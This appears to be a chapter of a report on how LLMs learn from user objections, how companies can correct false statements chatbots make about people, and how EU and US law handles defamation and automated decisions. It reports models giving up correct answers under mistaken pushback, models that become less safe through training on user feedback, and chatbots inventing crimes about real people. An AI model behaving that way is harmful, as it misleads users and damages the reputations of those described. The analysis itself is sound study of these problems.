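Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that real objections are useful and that the usual ways of evaluating answers hide this. They gave 1,000 real examples to the two models from their earlier test and asked for revisions with and without the user's objection. An LLM that could see the objection checked whether each revision had dealt with it. Including the objection raised the share of issues fixed from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen3-8B.

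Then an LLM judge compared the two revisions without seeing the objection. When only the revision made with the objection had fixed the issue, the judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time for Gemini and 54 percent for Qwen. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judge favoured style over substance. It nearly always detected an error inserted into one of two otherwise identical answers, so differences in style probably interfered with its judgments.

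The figures from real conversations depend on the checker, which agreed poorly with a human annotator. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the inserted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real examples. If the human and the checker each judged 80 percent of issues fixed, for instance, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed about 76 percent of the time.

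Random mistakes by the checker would tend to hide the benefit of objections, so they are unlikely to explain gains of 19 and 27 points. Biased mistakes might explain them, because the checker was looking for what the user had asked for, and a revision can echo an objection without solving the problem.

The finding about the judge is less certain. It covers only cases where the checker passed one revision and failed the other, and if the checker got some of these wrong, the judge may have been right. The inserted errors provide better evidence. On those, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55 percent of the time for Gemini and 81 percent for Qwen, so it still missed many corrections, but fewer than the real conversations suggest.

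This only partly answers Liu and colleagues. A reward model in their study scored the answers that used the objection higher 19 percent of the time when it was given only the original request, and 48 percent when it was also given the objection. Adding this information about what the user wanted raised the share considerably, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would predict, but not to a majority. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions, not training. An LLM judge scored WildBench, so bias may explain some of the decline there, but neither study shows how much.

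There is fairly good evidence that objections help a model correct the answer being challenged. Training on objections has less consistent benefits, which seem to depend heavily on which objections developers keep. The judge's bias is therefore a practical problem. Jin and colleagues' filter discarded rewrites that scored below the original, so it may have thrown out genuine corrections if its reward model also favours polish.

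Judges may be least reliable where users have the most to contribute. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 88 percent of the time for errors it could fix alone, but 72 percent of the time for errors it had needed the user's help to fix.

### Corrections for everyone and for one person

Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon and objects that it should be vegan. The objection is reasonable, but training a shared model on it could make bacon less likely for everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore used a model to label whether each objection would improve the answer for other people with the same question. The label was yes for 47.9 percent of them. A human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of a sample of these labels.

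By this test, a correction to a fare rule should change the model for everyone. The objection "I said YES or NO only" should too, because the user had put that instruction in the question. "Too long" shouldn't, if the user never asked for a short answer. "That isn't the rule in Canada" is harder to classify. The model shouldn't give everyone the Canadian rule, but it could learn to state which country its answer applies to.

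If a company trains a model on pooled objections about taste, the model will tend to follow the most common preference. Jin and colleagues studied 5,000 WildChat users and found that half preferred full answers and 36 percent preferred concise ones. Their method adds a summary of the user's preferences to the prompt during training, so the model learns to give short answers to people who want them.

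A company could also adapt a model to each person. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in more than 85 percent of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adjusted again. The judge was told to ignore factual accuracy, so the test shows only that the model learned a style. Factual objections are poorly suited to this approach because a personal model could learn to repeat its user's mistakes, and a valid correction would never reach anyone else.

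### Learning from mistaken objections

Self-distillation doesn't check whether the user is right, so a model that gives in easily can learn a lasting error from one user's mistake. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a user insists that it is Sydney. If the objection lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.30, its advantage is −1.15, and training makes the correct answer less likely for everyone. If the probability falls only to 0.94, the advantage is −0.01 and the objection does almost no harm.

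Some models are poorly suited to learning from objections. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested how a model responded, at three stages of training, when told its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers and fixed only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, objections would do more good than harm only if roughly 80 percent or more of the disputed answers were wrong.

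Removing mistaken objections from the data might not be enough. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training examples in which users give correct answers to maths problems and the model confirms them. Earlier research found that models trained on such examples also learn to confirm wrong answers. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that models trained with comments in the prompt may likewise learn to follow incorrect ones.

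Even well-meant feedback can have harmful effects. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) used a setup similar to Kleine Buening and colleagues' and repeatedly trained Qwen3 14B on its exchanges with simulated users. The model received harmful requests and the users praised its initial refusals, but it became progressively less safe.

Other users may object in bad faith. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these objections from honest ones, though they suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback. But such principles can't establish whether a user's claim is true. If a user tells a chatbot that a schoolteacher was never convicted of fraud, the same words could be a valid correction or an attempt to hide a real conviction.

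Before adding such an objection to the training data, a company could have someone check whether the chatbot's claim about the teacher was false. The company could then act on the finding without waiting for the next round of training.

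## Correcting false statements about a person

When a company confirms that its chatbot is wrong about the schoolteacher, it probably has no file on her to correct. The fraud story comes from the model's weights, which were shaped together by training on the whole data set.

Suppose a model gives the word "convicted" a 2 percent chance of following "Anna Berg, a teacher, was". It can do this without having seen any document that links her to a conviction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such inventions to the statistics of training. A model that can't tell false statements from facts will produce some false ones, and the tests that developers use then reward guessing. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

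Other falsehoods have a source. ChatGPT once called a court reporter a criminal after confusing him with the cases he had written about, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. A wrong web page or a confusion between two people at least gives the company something to investigate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that rectification, the legal correction of inaccurate personal data, presumes a specific error that somebody can trace, and that generated text rarely contains one.

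### Blocking the output

The simplest correction is a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it and withholds any that contains "Anna Berg". This works however the model words the false statement, but it also withholds every true answer about her and about everyone else with her name.

A narrower filter could withhold only answers that contain both "Anna Berg" and "fraud". It would let through "Anna Berg went to prison for stealing school funds" and block "Anna Berg has no conviction for fraud". A classifier based on meaning should do better on both sentences, though it will also make mistakes.

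OpenAI cited this problem when it refused to correct or erase a public figure's date of birth after he complained that ChatGPT kept getting it wrong, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). noyb is an Austrian non-profit that brings data-protection complaints, including his. OpenAI said it could block prompts such as his name, but only by filtering out everything about him, which may well be worse for someone in public life than a wrong date of birth.

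### Overriding the model

A company can also give the model better information when it answers, without changing the model itself. For example, it could add a standing instruction that Anna Berg, who teaches in a particular town, has no criminal record. To do this for thousands of people, the company would need a database and software that finds the right entry. Including the town helps to distinguish people with the same name, which a name filter can't do. But the company would have to maintain a list of people and the crimes they did not commit.

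Web search can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder the third. The answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. ChatGPT later stopped giving this answer, and heise online reports that noyb attributes the change to the chatbot's new internet access.

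A model doesn't always follow the documents it retrieves, and it can misreport them. James Keene, an American author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that he was described in one overview as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article didn't say so. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X over a subtler error. A US court had found that he sold securities without registering them, and the companies' AI tools reported this as a ruling that he had committed fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) sets out the documents, which support his claim that the court made no fraud ruling.

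If a model keeps repeating its original answer despite a correction, one remedy is to lower the probability of that answer while the model generates text. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) combines this with retrieving the relevant fact and adding it to the question. On three benchmarks, the method did better than existing ways of making many corrections, and it avoids the damage that repeated changes to the model's weights can cause.

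### Editing the weights

Model editing changes a few of the weights so that the model gives a different answer to one question. Many methods treat a layer of the network as a kind of memory. A vector k represents the subject, and multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix W produces a vector Wk that represents what the model recalls. If the right output is v*, the smallest change to the weights that produces it is

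$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any other input k₂, the output moves by the same correction, v* − Wk, multiplied by the overlap

$$s = \frac{k^\top k_2}{k^\top k}$$

A reworded question about the teacher with an overlap of 0.9 would get 90 percent of the correction, but a different Anna Berg with an overlap of 0.5 would also get half of it, even though it has nothing to do with her. Practical methods also try to protect a sample of other inputs, but an edit still has to spread to paraphrases without spreading to other people.

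Small overlaps matter once there are many edits. An overlap of 0.01 is harmless by itself, but after 1,000 edits the unwanted shifts add up to about 0.3 of a full correction if they point in random directions, and to 10 full corrections if they all point the same way.

Researchers usually test an edit for reliability (whether the model gives the new answer), generalization (whether it still does when the question is paraphrased) and locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same). *EtCon* (2025) applied these tests under fairly realistic conditions, with edits made one after another to the same model. The table gives average scores in percent for its own method, which fine-tunes the model on the new fact and then uses reinforcement learning to make it use the fact in free-form answers.

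| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, EtCon | Qwen2.5-7B, next best | Llama-3-8B, EtCon | Llama-3-8B, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 51.5 | 12.5 | 55.6 | 20.5 |
| COUNTERFACT | 44.2 | 13.3 | 48.2 | 40.3 |
| QAEdit | 56.8 | 21.1 | 55.7 | 32.5 |

EtCon clearly outperforms the other methods, but its locality scores are only 24 to 34 percent. It remained stable through 3,000 edits, while the reliability of a simple fine-tuning method fell from 16.6 percent to nearly zero.

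Other methods fail after far fewer edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested its own editor, LDKE, on models that handle images as well as text. After ten edits in a row, LDKE's scores for the edited facts, paraphrases and implied facts were all close to zero. LDKE relies on a component trained on the original model's weights, and each edit moves the model further from them. LiveEdit, an editor designed for long sequences, held steady through 100 edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method generalizes better than existing ones even after about 5,000 edits.

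A false biography usually contains several false claims, so the teacher might need several edits about one person. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies this case. On Llama-3.1-8B, its method's overall score fell from 67.3 percent after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2 percent after 40.

All these results come from small models, and the benchmarks mostly replace one short answer with another, such as a new employer for an old one. The results are only indirect evidence about removing a false accusation, where the right answer is that nothing happened. Editing also carries a privacy risk. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) found that the changes to the weights can reveal the data the company wanted to remove.

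### Unlearning and retraining

Editing supplies a new answer, whereas unlearning tries to make the model lose the old one. A common approach reverses ordinary training on the text to forget, while training continues normally on text to keep:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Each L is a loss, the average of −log p over the relevant text, and λ sets how strongly training protects everything else. If the model gives the fraud story a probability of 0.5, the loss on it is 0.69. Lowering the probability to 0.01 raises the loss to 4.6, which this objective rewards. Since the loss on the forgotten text can rise without limit, training can severely damage the rest of the model if λ is too small.

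A model that no longer repeats a claim may still contain it. According to *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), fine-tuning may change only how the model retrieves a fact, so paraphrased or adversarial questions can bring it back. This happens especially often when the target is a whole person or thing, because so many other facts connect to it. *FAME* (2025) tested unlearning on fictional actors, so it could compare the result with a model trained from scratch without them. Its example answers include both successes and failures. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tried editing methods for unlearning and calls for further safeguards before anyone uses them this way.

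Unlearning also fits the teacher's case poorly. If the model made up the fraud story, there is no training document to unlearn, and the company would have to use the chatbot's false answers as the text to forget. Erasing all of the model's information about her could backfire, since a model with less information about a person may guess more.

Retraining from scratch on cleaned data is the most thorough way to remove a false source. But the energy alone can cost several million dollars, as *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so no company will do it for one person. A company can instead clean the data for its next model, which it was going to train anyway.

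The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI offered to filter a person's verified data out of future training runs. The person had asked in June 2023 for all the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. When the regulator took up the case more than a year later, OpenAI answered that its training data has no index by person. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this wouldn't find every mention. It found no instance of the person's email address. The complainant didn't reply to the regulator's last letter, and the regulator closed the case as resolved.

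That person wanted access to data and objected to its use, but had not complained of a false statement. The same offer would do very little for the teacher, because removing her email address from the next training set wouldn't stop a model from inventing a conviction for someone with her name.

The deeper corrections don't necessarily last longer:

| Correction | When the company releases a new model | If somebody runs a copy of the model elsewhere |
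|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Still works | No effect |
| Instruction or retrieved document | Still works if the new model follows it | No effect |
| Weight edit or unlearning | Usually lost, so the company has to repeat it | Works on copies made afterwards |
| Retraining on cleaned data | Lasts only if the company cleans the data again | Works on copies of the retrained model |

### False one time in a thousand

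Suppose the company makes a correction and the chatbot now tells the fraud story in one answer out of 1,000. Someone who checks by asking a few times will almost certainly conclude that the problem is gone. If each answer is independent and false with probability p, the chance that n answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the falsehood at least once, a tester needs

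$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 0.001 this is 2,995 answers, or roughly 3/p. With 100 answers, the chance of catching it is under 10 percent.

A chatbot may have given a false answer even if later attempts fail to reproduce it. Journalists at The Decoder asked ChatGPT and four other chatbots about Holmen and could not get the murder story, as they report in *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. Even if all five chatbots told it once in 1,000 answers, asking each of them ten times would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing it. But noyb has not published evidence for its claim that the answer could be reproduced in other accounts. It has also not published Holmen's full chat history, so earlier messages may have influenced the reply.

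The same arithmetic applies to proving that a correction worked. If none of 2,995 answers contains the false statement, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, but it can never show that the rate is zero. Requiring all 2,995 answers to be free of the statement would also fail some good corrections. A correction that reduced the rate to one in 10,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

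The calculation covers only questions like those in the test. A model may respond safely to "Who is Anna Berg?" but not to "What was Anna Berg convicted of?" *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a pre-release test of this kind that asked about private individuals and about a lawsuit that didn't exist. The models mostly refused to write about the individuals, but results varied a lot with the name and the language. They almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in the one low-resource language tested. The developers released the models anyway, reasoning that other common open models did worse.

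Testing ten wordings in five languages to the same standard would take about 150,000 answers. An LLM judge would have to read them, and if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean answers, it would flag about 30 in each set of 2,995, along with perhaps three real falsehoods. A person could then check those 33 answers. The company can run this test, but the teacher can't, because she would have to open thousands of chats.

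The acceptable rate depends on how often people ask. If 50 people a year ask about the teacher, a rate of one in 1,000 means about a 5 percent chance that anyone reads the story in a given year. For a celebrity with a million enquiries, the same rate means around 1,000 false answers. A sensible standard would therefore limit the number of people likely to see the falsehood. It would also cover leading questions and require a new test whenever the model changes, so a company that only deletes the offending chat would meet none of its requirements.

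### Complaints under the GDPR

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate personal data without delay, and Article 16 gives people a right to have such data rectified. Both apply even when no decision has been made about the person, unlike the Article 22 right to contest automated decisions.

European regulators hold that the accuracy rule covers what a chatbot writes about people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a task force of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, stated in 2024 that technical difficulty doesn't excuse a company from the rule. The EDPB accepts output filters as one measure. It is not yet settled whether a filter alone, without changes to the model, can satisfy the rule.

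The disagreement is partly about whether a model's weights contain personal data. The Hamburg and Danish regulators have argued that a language model stores only statistical relationships between tokens, and no personal data. The EDPB holds that models trained on personal data can't always count as anonymous. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) describes both views. If Hamburg is right, there is nothing in the model itself to rectify, and the teacher can demand only that the outputs change. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen questions whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Most parents would take a statement about a fraud conviction as factual.

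The two noyb complaints could settle some of this, but they have moved slowly. The Austrian regulator passed the date-of-birth complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office. The last entry in noyb's log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, dates from January 2025, and the case was still pending that December. In Holmen's case, noyb relies on Article 5(1)(d) and wants the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model. According to the complaint, OpenAI had sent Holmen a template answer. It later told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). This complaint has also gone to Ireland, where Jansen reports the regulator was still handling it in October 2026. The Irish regulator's review of its five years of supervising AI, the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial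 Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has sections on transparency and the right to object but none headed accuracy or rectification.

### Defamation suits

A person can also sue for defamation, but the main obstacle in the United States has been proving fault. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of fraud and embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn add that Walters couldn't prove negligence or a right to damages.

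Later plaintiffs have a stronger argument because they had already complained to the company. Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. In Walters's case, by contrast, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false.

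The ruling decides only that Starbuck's claims could possibly succeed, and the court hasn't seen what the letters contained. The court also accepted for now his allegation that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots are unreliable sources about their own records, so he will need better evidence at trial. Google first responded, as quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, that the suit mostly concerned errors by Bard, its earlier chatbot, and that it had dealt with them in 2023. But the 22 statements date from August to October 2025. Starbuck had also sued Meta over statements by its AI, and they settled in August 2025.

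Keene makes the same argument about notice. He alleges that he complained in May 2025, that Google apologized privately, and that an AI Overview still described him as serving a life sentence in June 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, a federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint in October. Wolf River Electric, an electrical company, claims that Google's defamation cost it $24.7 million in 2024. Much of its case has been about which court should hear it. In January 2026, a judge ruled that Google had asked too late to move the case to federal court, The Volokh Conspiracy reported. Grybniak's two suits were only the eighth and ninth of their kind in the US, by that blog's count in June 2026.

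The teacher isn't a public figure, so she may not have to prove actual malice. Tennessee law, which Google wanted the court to apply to Starbuck, allows a claim based on negligence. She would need to show that someone else received the false statement, and a parent who asked about her could testify to that. Holmen might have failed on this point in an American court if nobody else had seen the answer, but his data-protection complaint doesn't require that anyone else saw it.

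Defamation claims have so far fared worse than data-protection ones, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, but in Germany a defamation claim has produced the quicker result. Two publishers asked a Munich court to stop Google's AI Overviews from repeating false claims about them. The court heard the case in April 2026 and issued a preliminary injunction on 28 May, holding Google directly responsible, PPC Land reports in *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google told reporters that the decision wasn't final and that it would appeal, according to Security Management. The order forbids specific claims and leaves Google to work out how to stop its system from generating them.

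## Legal rights to contest automated decisions

Seeking to reverse a loan refusal is a different legal claim from seeking to correct a false statement. In the EU, a refused applicant can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

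A company may automate such a decision only if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The GDPR doesn't spell out what this takes, but a lender can hardly meet these demands unless its systems have certain features:

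| What the applicant can demand | What the lender needs |
|---|---|
| Human intervention | A way for staff to suspend or replace the automated decision |
| A chance to state her view | A channel for facts the model has no feature for, such as a new job |
| A chance to contest the decision | A record of the inputs, model version and threshold, and a way to rerun the case with corrected inputs |
| An explanation | A method of finding out which inputs led to this result |

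### Whose decision it is

Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies, so an applicant first has to know which company made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision.

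The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, perhaps neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

The Court did not set a percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. In the case before it, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A lender that turns down 98 of every 100 people below a cut-off is in much the same position. If its staff instead approved 40 of those 100 after looking at their income, SCHUFA would have a better argument that the lender made the decision.

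### What the explanation must contain

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because the phrase appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding. Article 15, however, gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that this information includes an explanation of how a company used a person's data to reach the result.

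A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the customer can understand. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

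The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation is usually a weak basis for a challenge because it may omit the incorrect figure. But the Court also linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest, so a refused applicant can argue that an explanation is inadequate if it gives her nothing to check.

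### When a person approves the result

Article 22 covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, so a company can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Two disputes between drivers and ride-hailing companies in Amsterdam tested how much that employee has to do.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud and said its staff had made the decisions. The district court accepted this in March 2021. In April 2023, the court of appeal reversed the ruling because Uber hadn't shown what its staff had examined or what qualifications they had. The court considered their involvement little more than symbolic. In the parallel case against Ola, the courts also found that Ola had made automated decisions when its system deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips it classified as invalid.

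*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) describes how the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some with low ratings. The regulator found that Uber had made prohibited automated decisions and failed to tell drivers about them. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

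Hennis argues that a company can't pass this duty to its software supplier, because the duty belongs to whoever makes the decision about the person. This is right for Uber, which both built and used the software. But after the SCHUFA judgment, a supplier whose score largely determines the outcome may itself be making a decision.

Hennis proposes judging a review by whether the reviewer has the authority to disagree, can see why the system flagged the person, and has the time and training to reach a different result. He also thinks reviewers should overrule the system often enough to show that they can. But the number of reversals is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the model made. Suppose staff review 1,000 automated refusals and reverse 5. If the model made 5 mistakes, they may have caught them all, but if it made 100, they missed at least 95. A company could also reverse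 a few cases at random to make its reviews look independent. It would be better to give a sample of cases to people who haven't seen the model's result and compare their decisions.

### The same test in other laws

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Article 22A covers significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Companies can now automate such decisions more freely than in the EU, though Article 22B keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires companies to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful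 involvement.

California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and cover only decisions made without human involvement, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Colorado's law, which starts on the same day, covers any system whose output "materially influences" a decision about a loan, job, home or other important service. It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect.

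California and Colorado both define what a human reviewer has to do. California's rules don't apply if a human properly reviews the case before the decision, while Colorado lets people demand a human review after a bad outcome. The table compares California's test with the definition in the Senate's May 2026 text of Colorado's law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026).

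| | California: human involvement | Colorado: meaningful human review |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | To make or change the decision | To approve, modify or override it |
| Evidence | The output and any other relevant information | Relevant primary evidence that is available |
| Understanding | How to interpret and use the output | Its intended use, its limitations, the kinds of input and the main factors behind it |
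| Safeguard against rubber-stamping | Must analyse the output | Must not default to the output, and must have training |

Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, though they weren't yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes how the rules treat an employer who says that a person made the decision. If the employer looked at a candidate's score or ranking before or during the decision, the rules presume that the score or ranking materially influenced the outcome. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker independently examined substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has departed from the system's output also helps.

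In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of this review. A manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list can't rebut it.

So in all these places, an organization can have fewer legal duties to people if its staff properly examine cases before deciding. One reasonable argument for this is that someone has already weighed the evidence, but the applicant may have had no chance to comment on it. A careful loan officer who reads a file that lists the wrong debts will probably refuse the applicant, who will then have fewer rights than if a computer alone had refused her.

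Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. The organization has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't require it to reconsider. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

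Under the Act's general timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in May 2026, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to postpone the requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not Article 86 itself, so it is unclear how far people can use the right before then. For now, the GDPR gives an applicant refused by an automated system a more secure legal basis for a challenge.

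### A bare right and a right with a procedure

Article 22 lets people contest a decision but sets no procedure for doing so. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban distinguish open-ended rights like this one from rights whose procedure the law specifies. They also ask whether the law provides a standard for deciding who is right, or only a process.

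An open-ended right can suit many kinds of decision, but it leaves the company to design the process for challenging its own decisions. The GDPR sets a general limit of one month, extendable by two, for responding to requests under Article 22, but it doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer must consider or on what grounds they must change the decision.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, if a person disputes an item in her credit report, the credit bureau has to investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information during the investigation. It must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the item within five business days. If the item is wrong or the bureau can't verify it, the bureau has to correct or delete it. The rule about unverifiable items matters most, because it means she doesn't always have to prove the mistake herself.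 If the bureau upholds the item, she can add a short statement to her file.

This procedure lets the applicant dispute the data but not the decision. Suppose the bureau corrects her debts from 15,000 to 8,000, which would raise her score in the earlier example from 0.35 to 0.56, above the threshold of 0.5. The lender still doesn't have to reopen her case, so she may have to apply again. She also can't use the procedure to argue that the threshold is too strict.

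Colorado combines correction with reconsideration of the decision. Under the adopted rules, Staney reports, an organization has to meet these deadlines:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Explain the system's role after a bad outcome | 30 days |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Acknowledge a request for human review | 10 days |
| Complete the review | 45 days |

AI may not assist in the review. This prevents one model from checking another when both make the same mistakes, but it also means reviewers can't use software to find errors they would miss when tired.

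Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, the applicant can have wrong facts about her corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She could have the lender correct errors in her recorded debts, but not the 0.35. To contest that, she would have to ask for a review of the decision, which the lender has to provide only where "commercially reasonable".

An August draft of the rules listed factors for judging this, including the harm, the cost and the organization's size. Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that the draft set a presumption in favour of a review if someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. It also required organizations to suspend the bad outcome during the review where possible. Suspension can matter more than the 45-day deadline, because someone who loses a home can't wait that long to get it back.

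### Reasons that a person can use

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) also required an organization to tell people the main reasons for a bad outcome, any score it relied on and the data behind that score. It had to identify any inference it drew, such as a guess about someone's social class from their address and job history. On request, it also had to give the system's version number and name every source of the data. The main reasons had to be explained accurately, so an organization couldn't use a system too opaque to explain.

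Under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" counted as a sufficiently specific reason. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, shows why this may not be enough. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because its records show four months of relevant experience and it requires twelve. If she knows both numbers, she can dispute the record or argue that an earlier job should count, but if she knows only that the employer considered her employment history, she has to guess what went wrong.

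In California, according to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must tell people on request how an automated system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used the result. It must also let people opt out of the automated decision, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it.

The rules have exceptions, including for some hiring and admissions systems that assess ability and don't unlawfully discriminate. They also cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's law has no minimum size. An applicant refused by a small California lender may therefore have to rely on federal law, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

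Trade secrets can limit these explanations. In the EU, a regulator or court decides whether a company may withhold information. Colorado's law lets the organization withhold a trade secret if it tells the person that it has done so, but the person still doesn't know whether the withheld information would have helped them.

### Who can enforce the right

A person in the EU can complain to a regulator, sue and claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR. In the US, people can sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Colorado's new law gives people rights to information and review but no new right to sue. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce those rights, and until 2030 the office must usually give an organization 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. People can still bring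 discrimination claims under existing law.

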